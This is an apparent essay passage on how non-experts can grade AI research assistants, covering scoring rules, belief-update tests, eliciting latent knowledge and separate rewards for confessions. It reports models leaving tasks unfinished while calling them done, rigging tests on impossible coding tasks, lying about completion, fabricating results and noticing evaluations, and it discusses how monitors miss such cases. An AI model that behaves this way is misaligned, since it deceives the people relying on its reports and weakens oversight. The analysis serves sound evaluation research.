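Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. A forecaster who reports 0.7 scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, which averages 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. A forecaster who reports 1.0 scores 0 if it happens and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 0.30. In general, for a true chance t and a report p,

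expected score = t(1 − t) + (p − t)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals t. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and the outcome, the average penalty would be 0.42 for the honest forecast of 0.7 and only 0.30 for the exaggerated forecast of 1.0, so training on it would teach an assistant to overstate its confidence.

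The Brier score measures the track record that Goldman thought was perhaps the novice's best evidence, and a grader needs only the forecasts, the outcomes and some arithmetic to calculate it. The score reflects both calibration and resolution, the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

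The average score is a poor measure of how well an assistant predicts rare disasters. Suppose the water manager's assistant says there is a 2% chance that the lining will leach, and the true chance is 20%. With £2 million to save and £10 million to lose, she should refuse the order if the chance is above one in six. Yet an assistant that makes this mistake on every such question scores only 0.032 worse on average than an honest one. She would learn more by collecting a hundred events to which it gave a 2% chance and counting how many happened. If its estimates are sound, she should expect about two, and a count near twenty would suggest that it understates the risk.

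### Predictable updates

The martingale property lets a grader look for errors in updating without waiting for outcomes. Under this property, a reasoner who follows Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, cannot expect her confidence to rise or fall, because if she expected a change she should already have made it.

Suppose an assistant gives a 0.6 probability that the lining is safe and is waiting for a laboratory test. The test comes back clean with probability 0.8 if the lining is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. A clean result has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and would raise the estimate to 0.48/0.64 = 0.75. A bad result has a probability of 0.36 and would lower it to 0.12/0.36 = 0.33. Weighted by the probability of each result, the two new estimates average 0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.33 = 0.6, the same as the starting estimate. Someone with confirmation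 bias who starts at 0.6 can expect to finish higher, because she will read either result as support.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test. They record a model's belief before and after it reasons about each of many questions, then fit a line:

change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The martingale score is the estimated slope β₁, which should be zero for a good Bayesian. A positive slope means that the model tends to become more confident in claims it already favoured and less confident in claims it doubted, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. At a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains 0.06 on average relative to one that starts at 0.2.

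They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference had accepted a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model reasoned step by step with no special instruction, with an instruction to think critically, or with an instruction to argue only for its existing view. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. These figures are per reasoning step, so the bias may build up over a long argument. Telling models to think critically made almost no difference on average. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

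Higher scores were associated with worse forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, the score for always guessing 50%, while a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score worse than 0.25. The evidence on paper reviews is less clear. A figure caption reports a positive relationship in every setting, but according to the limitations section, the study does not demonstrate one for paper reviews, possibly because acceptance decisions are too noisy.

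He and colleagues had another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning step by step and give its own probability as an independent observer, rather than reading beliefs from inside the models. The score therefore partly measures how the written argument would shift a reader's beliefs. That isn't quite the same as what the model believes, but it may be more useful to an evaluator who sees only the text. Two human raters gave probabilities that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, on about 20 problems each.

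A positive slope can also arise when a model starts out underconfident and then updates correctly. The martingale property describes what a reasoner should expect given her own beliefs, which may be miscalibrated. Suppose the claims a model initially puts at 0.7 are true 90% of the time, and those it puts at 0.3 are true 10% of the time. Good evidence will push the first group up and the second down, so the slope will be positive even if the model handles the evidence perfectly. In forecasting, the link between positive slopes and poor accuracy counts against this explanation, since underconfident forecasters should become more accurate as they become more confident. On r/ChangeMyView there are no outcomes to check, so the explanation remains open.

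A slope of zero doesn't show that an assistant updates well either, since an assistant that never changes its mind, or changes it at random, also gets one. The measure is better at detecting certain habits. Suppose agent C, which made up its starting estimate in the loan example, did so in many reports, sometimes claiming to have started at 95% and sometimes at 5%. Its moves towards the middle would be predictable from the starting points, and the slope would be clearly negative, though the grader would need many reports to see it. She cannot use the score to judge whether agent B's drop to 35% was the right size.

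### Answers that fit together

People often judge a witness by whether the parts of her story agree. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a training method on a similar idea. Their main quantity, mutual predictability, measures how well a model can guess each answer in a set after seeing all the others:

sum over all questions i of log P(answer i | question i, the other questions and answers)

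If the model assigns probability 0.9 to each of ten answers, the natural log probabilities sum to −1.05, compared with −5.11 if it assigns each 0.6. A higher total suggests that the answers share a single idea.

Giving every question the same answer would also make the set very predictable. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Their algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds others one at a time and revises earlier ones, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on its own labels, without any human answers.

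The results were good enough that Wen and colleagues at first suspected a mistake. The method judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on the correct labels. On a test of common misconceptions, it reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct labels. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies, it reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on ordinary human labels. It also identified which of two blog posts a man had written about 80% of the time, while human annotators were right 60% of the time.

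This is encouraging for an evaluator who lacks expertise, since nobody had to know the answers. But the method can only bring out a concept that the model already has and that stands out in the data. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this preference, and the method did no better than guessing.

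Answers can also be consistent but wrong. A well-read physicist in 1880 could have answered dozens of questions about light, and each answer would have helped a listener predict the rest, but most of them would have wrongly assumed a luminiferous aether. Mutual predictability would have given this physicist a high score, and might have penalised a colleague who had begun to doubt the aether but hadn't yet worked out what followed.

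Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind on deliberately difficult data. In one experiment, models had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options, after the researchers had added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Agreement is apparently a much more prominent feature for a model than grammar is, and these methods tend to pick out the most prominent feature. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

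A research report will often contain questions that have no answer yet, and a good method should show low confidence on them. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, which have no agreed truth value. The methods were about as confident on the values as on the mathematics. The mixture is unrealistic, as the paper acknowledges, and the experiments used older Llama models that answered without reasoning first. They also used a variant of Wen and colleagues' algorithm that needs less compute, instead of the original. A stronger model might do better, but the paper's broader warning would still apply. People need these methods most where nobody has the answers, and a method can fail there without anyone noticing.

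### Seven ways of not seeking the truth

In January 2026, *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from the Anthropic AI Safety Fellows programme, combined several of these measures. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge, through reasoning, the beliefs it absorbed in training. It gives the example of a chatbot in 1543, trained largely on church texts, that is asked about Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. If the chatbot believes the theory but denies it to avoid angering a clergyman, it is dishonest. If it says the theory is false because the Pope says so, it may be honest, but it isn't seeking the truth. To do that, it would have to consider how well each theory explains and predicts what astronomers observe.

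That doesn't explain when a model should challenge its beliefs. Answering "when the change is towards the truth" doesn't help someone who doesn't know the truth, so the study lists seven failures and looks for a measure of each.

| Failure | How it shows | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealing conceptual confusion | Long technical detail around a hole in the argument | AI judge |
| Over-optimising for acceptability | Leaving out a relevant fact because it may offend | AI judge |
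| Parroting common wisdom | Stock ideas, some barely relevant, in place of new ones | AI judge |
| Confirmation bias | Updates that favour the starting view | Martingale score |
| Latent sycophancy | Fewer good counterarguments after the user gives an opinion | Comparison of the reasoning with and without the opinion |
| Inconsistent beliefs | Answers that don't fit together | Mutual predictability |
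| Lack of predictive power | Claims too vague for anything to disprove | Whether the answer helps another model predict web search results |

The judge, which has models debate the answer, was the best of about a dozen designs. After calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores on a set of hard conceptual questions correlated at 0.595 with human annotation, about as closely as the two NeurIPS committees' average scores agreed in 2021. That is a good result for such vague qualities. But choosing the best of so many judges on a small amount of human data tends to overstate how good the winner is, and according to the study, it is unclear whether the correlation would hold once developers trained a model to score well with the judge. Also, if the annotators cannot tell real conceptual clarity from a good imitation, a judge that agrees with them can't either.

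Latent sycophancy is the most troubling failure on the list for process grading. Ordinary sycophancy involves telling a user what she wants to hear, perhaps while knowing better. The study tested whether a user's opinion also affects the reasoning itself. It used binary questions where the wrong answer is easier to justify, and had the user support that answer without giving a reason. The model then became less likely to mention, or even hint at, the less obvious but more sensible considerations against it. If the water manager mentions that she hopes the lining is safe, her assistant may never consider acidic water, and a grader who reads its reasoning will find no suppressed objection. The study did not look inside the model, and acknowledges that the model might still have thought of those points without writing them down.

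The study also adapted its consistency measure, mutual predictability, from yes-or-no labels to free text and compared it with models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The correlation was surprisingly strong, and differences in length and style did not explain it. However, LMArena ratings record what people prefer, which is the signal that truth-seeking measures are meant to improve on. A more informative result is that models with only pretraining, the first stage in which they learn to predict text, judged consistency best. Larger pretrained models did better, but among models tuned to follow instructions, larger ones did worse. The study suggests that pretraining rewards truth and instruction tuning rewards preference, so a larger tuned model has more room to store things like response style. The results are consistent with this explanation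 but do not establish it.

The measure of predictive power failed. The models that were supposed to benefit from the responses disagreed about which ones helped, and the scores did not correlate with LMArena ratings. A working measure could have helped evaluators automatically catch vague claims, which are a common way to avoid being wrong.

Some of the models in the study date from before mid-2024, so its figures for how well models do are out of date. The study is presented as setting the stage, not as conclusive. The relationships between measures may still hold, but nobody has shown that they do for current systems. The project has also released TruthSeekingGym, an open-source framework in early beta that lets other researchers compute many of these measures and train models on them.

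### Turning the measures into rewards

Training needs a score that an assistant can't easily raise by bad means. The Brier score has the best claim to this, and Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used it to change how models learn to reason. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer and admitting ignorance earns nothing. They had the model state a confidence q with each answer and rewarded it with

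c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. If an answer has a chance t of being right and the model honestly reports q = t, its expected reward is t − t(1 − t), or t². This grows with t, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The choice of scoring rule matters here. With the logarithmic score, which is also proper, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, report zero confidence, and earn 0. An honest answer with an even chance would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, so the model would learn to be deliberately wrong on hard questions.

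Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, one or both paragraphs were missing. The researchers measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. The error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% and 62.1%). The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, where the error averaged 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the new reward. But an average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy would still be a serious problem for the water manager.

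The truth-seeking study trained a model on forecasting questions, with the Brier score as the reward. This improved the model's forecasts more than training it to imitate examples did. It improved both calibration and resolution, while imitation made calibration worse. The trained model also became less inclined to shape its answers to be acceptable, although the reward did not measure this.

Many research questions have no answer to compare with a forecast. For these, the study introduced a reward for coverage. Someone lists the considerations in a human-written discussion of the question, and the model's reward is the share of them it mentions. The model is not penalized for raising points the human missed or for reaching a different conclusion. An evaluator without expertise in the field could apply this checklist, provided someone competent wrote the discussion. The obvious weakness is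 that a model that mentions seven of the eight considerations in a discussion, along with fifty others, scores as well as one that mentions only those seven.

Coverage training worked very well on its own data. The study also reports very large improvements in other domains and on other measures, apparently because the model learned to reason at much greater length. The model began to organise its answers as forecasting reports with probabilities, although neither the training questions nor the rewards involved forecasting. As far as the researchers could tell, it had become better at thinking of considerations but not obviously better at weighing them. Training on coverage first and then on Brier scores worked poorly.

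Another approach is to show a model examples of good updating. He and colleagues describe work on "Bayesian teaching" by Linlu Qiu and others, who found that language models did not update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation as a Bayesian would. Qiu's team trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. This requires a problem simple enough for someone to compute the ideal answer. Nobody can compute it for two economic studies of student loans, because the economists disagree about the likelihoods that the calculation needs.

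Clymer's proposal assumes that an assistant can learn a general disposition to seek the truth. The study's transfer results count against this, although the large gains from coverage training are an exception. When models were trained on one measure or domain and tested on another, training made no difference or did harm about half the time. Only two pairs of training and test measures showed significant transfer, and both were within a single domain. On conceptual questions, training for consistency reduced conceptual confusion. On forecasting questions, training for accuracy improved consistency. No set-up in that comparison made forecasts more accurate.

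The study also compared system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and found no correlation between how much a prompt helped with forecasting and how much it helped with judging papers. This is only weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated, because the best and worst prompts differed by just 0.02 in average Brier score, which left little variation to correlate, and conference acceptance is noisy. It is safer to conclude that "seeks the truth" may describe several loosely related skills, so a developer who grades one of them can't assume that the rest will follow.

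### AI forecasters and the best people

The models in the truth-seeking study had Brier scores between 0.20 and 0.27 on forecasting questions, and the human crowd did better, at 0.15. AI forecasting has since improved a great deal. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark and said people were still ahead of AI systems. It projected that AI systems could overtake its general community by April 2026 and its selected Pro Forecasters by mid-2027.

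In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that parity here means the two were statistically indistinguishable. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

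*Tetlock Among the Machines* warned in August that tournament placings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests, and ForecastBench is a different test from the one behind Metaculus's projection. Even so, a non-expert can now reasonably treat the best AI forecasters as roughly equal to the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. One developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but such stories are weaker evidence because people who lose small stakes don't make the news.

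These systems are mostly language models inside software that divides up a question, gathers data and sometimes has several models debate each other. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an essay on what AI forecasters cannot yet do, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. The specialised systems' advantage seems to come largely from effort. For example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents for one question and watched Vatican newsletters for another. Customers already rely on such forecasts. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the start-up Mantic supplies an American company with scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government.

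An evaluator can verify this success without understanding Ethiopian politics. It also shows that AI systems can reach good probabilities on messy questions where nobody could have given them the answer. It is less clear how far this shows a general willingness to get things right, because the start-ups tune their software for forecasting, and Redwood Research's version of the test would rule out such tuning.

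### Questions that never resolve

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay from July 2026, describes asking FutureSearch's system for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the system had read several websites and answered 7%. It gave sensible reasons, including that at least 200 viruses cause colds. It also pointed out that the country doesn't routinely track colds across the population, so people might not be able to tell in 2040 whether the rate had halved. The forecast can't be given a Brier score until then, and it may not be possible even at that point.

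The water manager's question has a similar delay, and it will never resolve if she refuses the lining, because she is asking what will happen if she approves it. Forecasters call such questions conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top human forecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not tell her whether the lining itself causes leaching. If the utilities that buy cheap linings also tend to have soft water, the assistant could correctly predict more leaching among them even though the lining isn't the cause.

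She can score the assistant on related questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a twelve-month laboratory test will find the compound above a certain level. She can also have it forecast old cases, as start-ups already do when they rerun their systems on past events using only data from before the event. Linings from 2005, for example, would now provide twenty-year outcomes. However, the assistant may have read about those outcomes in training, and a 2005 lining may differ chemically from a new one. In both cases she is trusting that skill on the questions she can score extends to the one she can't.

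The martingale score and mutual predictability work on questions that never resolve, because neither uses an outcome. If the assistant's estimate for the lining drifts towards "safe" every month whatever the evidence, she has good reason to distrust it. But an assistant can pass both tests while relying on a false assumption. The physicist of 1880 could have followed Bayes's rule exactly while assuming in all his likelihoods that the aether existed, and his estimates would have had no predictable drift.

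The same difficulty is worse in much of alignment research, because people may never learn whether a conceptual argument about a future AI system was sound. In the truth-seeking study, only the debate-based judge is aimed directly at such questions, and the evidence for its accuracy is that people agreed with it.

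## Can an assistant be trained to report its findings honestly?

The scores described so far apply to what an assistant writes. An assistant could revise its beliefs well and then tell the evaluator something else, and the evaluator could not detect this from a good score for the text. Clymer's second premise, that the agents' reports are faithful to what they believe and did, therefore needs separate evidence.

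### Honest, truthful and calibrated reports

An assistant is honest if it states what it believes. Suppose the water manager's assistant works from a laboratory table with two columns swapped, concludes that the lining is safe, and reports that. Its report is honest but may well be wrong. A second assistant concludes from other data that the lining leaches, but reports that it is safe because the manager seems to want that answer. The second report is dishonest even if the lining is safe and the report is therefore true.

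An assistant's truthfulness depends on whether its claims are true, whatever it believes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of truthfulness on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.4, but its responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because it made more claims in each response. Neither figure shows whether the model believed its false claims.

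An assistant can honestly report being 90% sure and still be badly calibrated, if such claims are true only 60% of the time. A cruder test of calibration is whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The benchmark AA-Omniscience has 6,000 expert-level questions. Of the questions a model doesn't get right, it measures the share the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partly right answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that the share was 86% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model with a higher share can still make fewer errors. One that gets 80 questions in 100 right and answers 17 of the other 20 wrongly has a share of 85%, while one that gets 40 right and answers 22 of the other 60 wrongly has a share of 37%.

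Honesty is the hardest of the three to grade, because the grader would have to know what the assistant believes. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) describes a language model that, when asked what happens if you break a mirror, answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked whether that is true, the same model might well answer that it is a superstition. The model had learned to continue text, and text about broken mirrors often continues with bad luck, so the two answers need not mean that it knew one thing and said another, as they would seem to in a person.

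A developer could mark the first answer wrong and "nothing, that's just superstition" right. From a few such examples, the model might learn to call everything a superstition, including the danger of putting a fork in an electrical socket. More varied examples would rule that out but might still teach the model to give whatever answer would be most popular on a question-and-answer website. Many rules besides telling the truth fit any finite list of approved answers.

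### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) turned this into a precise problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in footage from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might keep a diamond on screen by tampering with the camera.

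If the predictor correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show, it must in some sense represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra output attached to the predictor, to answer questions about such facts. The obvious method is to train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it still answers honestly in harder ones.

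They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator would search those points for the diamond and report which room it is in. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It calculates what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

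In the cases below, the question is always whether the diamond is still in the vault. The first three are in the training data.

| Case | Truth | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The diamond sits in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out past the camera | No | No | No | No |
| A thief clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | No | No |
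| A plan nobody can follow feeds the camera a false image | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training case right, so training doesn't favour either one, and more cases of the same kind wouldn't change that. Labelling mistakes would make the problem worse. If the people who label the data got 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, the direct translator would disagree with those 10 labels. The human simulator would reproduce the mistakes and match every label, so training would favour it.

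For a research assistant, the finished report plays the role of the camera. The manager can reward correct answers to questions she can check, such as whether a cited study exists or an average is right. On these questions, an assistant that reports what it found and one that reports what she would believe after reading the report will both earn full reward. The two will give different answers when she asks whether anything in the discarded data pointed to leaching.

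Christiano and colleagues considered a series of remedies, and Astral Codex Ten explains several of them. A clever operator could deliberately fool the human observers and then label the case truthfully, which would penalise a reporter that simulates the observers. But the reporter could simulate the operator instead, and would still answer wrongly about tricks that no operator had thought of. Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, because simulating a whole human mind ought to be more work than translating from a predictor that has already located the diamond. That fails if the predictor's concepts are so remote from ours (a separate entry for every atom, say) that translating them is harder than simulating a human. A third idea is to swap in a predictor that works quite differently and see whether the reporter is confused. An honest translator should be, just as an honest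 Chinese interpreter would be confused by a recording in Klingon. None of the dozen or so strategies seemed entirely satisfactory.

In 2021 the three were optimistic that within a year they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least understand why it is so difficult. There has been some progress. Wen and colleagues' unsupervised method uses no human labels, so it doesn't reward a model for reproducing human errors. But Canavan and colleagues found that such methods tend to pick out whatever is most prominent in the data. What people would believe is probably prominent too. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which describes a later research project on the problem, says that the most common way to find out what a model knows is still some variation on asking it.

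### Agents that oversell their work

Asking an assistant about its own work is more effective with current systems than the theory might suggest. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on misaligned behaviour mentioned earlier, found that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left large tasks unfinished and reported them as done. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it usually told him at once that it hadn't.

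In one case he asked the model to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program start other work while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Each statement in the summary could pass as true, but a reader would think the program had been converted.

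Other omissions were simpler. One agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. Another wrote a set of questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but included an intermediate answer in the questions. It presented a neatly formatted sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues.

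Greenblatt says he almost never saw an AI system volunteer that it might have done a poor job. He guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission. He thinks the resulting behavior is closer to motivated reasoning than to deliberate sabotage. Still, he would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest.

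His examples suggest that an evaluator should ask specific questions before she relies on a report, which takes almost no effort and little expertise. For this purpose, "Which parts of the task did you skip?" is a better question than "Is this good?". The examples do not show that the problem of latent knowledge is solved, because he asked about matters he could check, such as whether a program used the new functions, and on those a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answer.

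Greenblatt also used fresh copies of the model as reviewers. They did reasonably well on simple cases, but misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs in which the model cheated tended to accomplish less but look better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to real progress.

In the spring of 2026, he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. Companies have a commercial reason to fix problems their customers notice, such as unreliable coding, but fewer customers will notice a subtly overstated research finding.

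### What the developers' own tests show

AI companies measure some of this behaviour in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Bowkis and colleagues cite two of these measurements as evidence that the behaviour gets worse on harder tasks. They write that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lies about having finished in 29% of samples.

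The second figure matches OpenAI's system card and comes from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which found rates of 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex on the same task. Apollo saw no deceptive actions from GPT-5.5 on its other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% applies to one unusual situation. But Apollo also found that GPT-5.5 remarked that it might be in an alignment test in 22% of samples, up from 17% for an early version of GPT-5.4, so its good behaviour on the other tests is weaker evidence.

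Two summaries of Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 report the same 45% result from an evaluation of cheating on coding tasks. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* explains that Anthropic gives the model tasks it cannot complete honestly and counts how often it tries to cheat the tests, once with ordinary instructions and once with a system prompt against cheating.

| Model | Ordinary instructions | With the prompt against cheating |
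| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Natural 20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* calls the fall to 12.5% the clearest safety advance in the card. The improvement is in following instructions, since without the prompt the newest of the three models cheated as often as the oldest. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 runs, in which case the difference between 25% and 12.5% could easily be chance.

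The 45% and the 29% measure different things, so comparing them does not show which company's model is more honest. An agent can cheat without misreporting anything, by rigging a test and openly saying so, or lie without cheating, by saying it has finished when the tests still fail. Lying is the greater danger to someone relying on a research report, because she could discount a result if she knew how the agent had got it.

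Most real tasks are possible, so rates in ordinary work are much lower. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it continue recorded coding sessions of OpenAI staff from a fixed point, using simulated tools. An automated monitor graded the severity of any misalignment from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 was rated slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, with nearly all of the misalignment at low severity. One behaviour that became more common was acting as though existing work was its own.

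The monitor can also miss or underrate serious cases. It caught 97.6% of them in a small set of 21 transcripts. OpenAI then removed each known type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions in turn, to simulate a type that nobody had yet described. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or above, but fewer than half at severity 3, and human reviewers mainly look at cases rated 3 or above. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases at the lower levels.

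The trend since then is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a greater tendency than GPT-5.5's to go beyond what the user intended, though the absolute rates are low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This rate covers all such behaviour, and OpenAI's examples include making up research results.

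Cheating on this scale can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR praised OpenAI for catching the behaviour through its own monitoring and disclosing it.

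Anthropic's later models may have improved. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the system card of May 2026, lists considerably better honesty among the changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. That is an overall verdict, so the model could still oversell its work as often as its predecessors did.

Such verdicts call for caution. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, as it would among the followers of Goldman's guru. A model's written reasoning provides a further check only while it reflects how the model reaches its answers. It has remained fairly informative overall, with some declines. Greenblatt adds that overselling is most common at the limit of what a model can do.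 That limit moves with each release, so a fixed set of tests can show steady improvement while users who give each new model tasks at its limit see little change.

### Rewarding the admission separately

In December 2025, OpenAI published work on a training method it calls confessions, in which a model receives one reward for its answer and a separate reward for what it admits about its own conduct.

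Training can teach an agent to hide what it skipped if a single grade covers both its work and its report of that work. Suppose an agent skips the hardest part of a task, and the grader notices an undeclared omission 30% of the time. If the agent claims to have finished, it scores 1 when the grader misses the omission and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.7. If it admits the omission, it scores only 0.5.

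Now suppose the agent first hands in its work, and that grade is final. It then writes a confession, which a grader scores only for honesty, with 1 for an account judged honest and 0 for one judged false. Admitting the omission no longer costs anything. Let d be the chance that the grader sees through a false denial and a the chance that the grader recognises a true admission. A denial earns 1 − d on average and an admission earns a, so honesty pays when

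a + d > 1

If d is still 0.3, the grader has to credit an admission more than 70% of the time. That seems achievable, because an agent that says "I never ran the third experiment" has told the grader where to look, and the grader can then confirm in a minute an omission they would rarely have found unaided.

Greenblatt's attempts to stop his agents from quitting early offer an informal comparison. He set up the software so that an agent could end its session only by printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task. Agents sometimes printed the statement when it was plainly false, but they usually answered honestly when he asked them afterwards. Telling the truth during the session meant more work, whereas nothing comparable depended on the later answer. This fits the case for separate rewards, although it was not a controlled test and the two situations differed in other ways.

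The inequality also implies that the method should fail when the grader cannot judge the flaw herself. Suppose the assistant included four studies that used the wrong solvent. A grader who doesn't know chemistry will almost never detect a false denial, so d might be 0.05. She may also doubt a true admission, and if she believes it only half the time, denial earns 0.95 and admission 0.5. The agent again does best by telling her what she would believe anyway, which is the human simulator's strategy. Confessions should therefore work best for reporting what an agent did, which its session records can settle, and worst for reporting whether its judgement was sound.

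An agent also can't confess to a problem it hasn't noticed, as with the assistant that worked from the table with swapped columns. Training could make agents more willing to disclose doubts they already have without helping them notice more problems.

Developers can easily undo the separation by accident. If they use confessions to mark down the answers, or discard versions of a model that confess a lot, training again penalizes admitting a fault. Yet if they leave the first grade alone, a misleading claim to have finished still scores 0.7. The main report may then keep overselling the work, with the correction in a separate statement that the manager has to ask for and read.

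False confessions are another problem. Suppose serious misconduct occurs in one task in 400, the rate OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model confesses to 90% of it but also confesses falsely in 2% of the tasks where it did nothing serious. In 40,000 tasks, there would be 90 true confessions and 798 false ones, so only about one in ten would be true. This is tolerable when each confession identifies a line of code or a missing experiment, but checking them would take a lot of work if evaluators had to repeat the research each time.

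## Do evaluators end up rewarding agreement and persuasion?

A grader can use a model's confession to locate flaws, but in an ordinary report she has to find them herself, and training changes which flaws remain.

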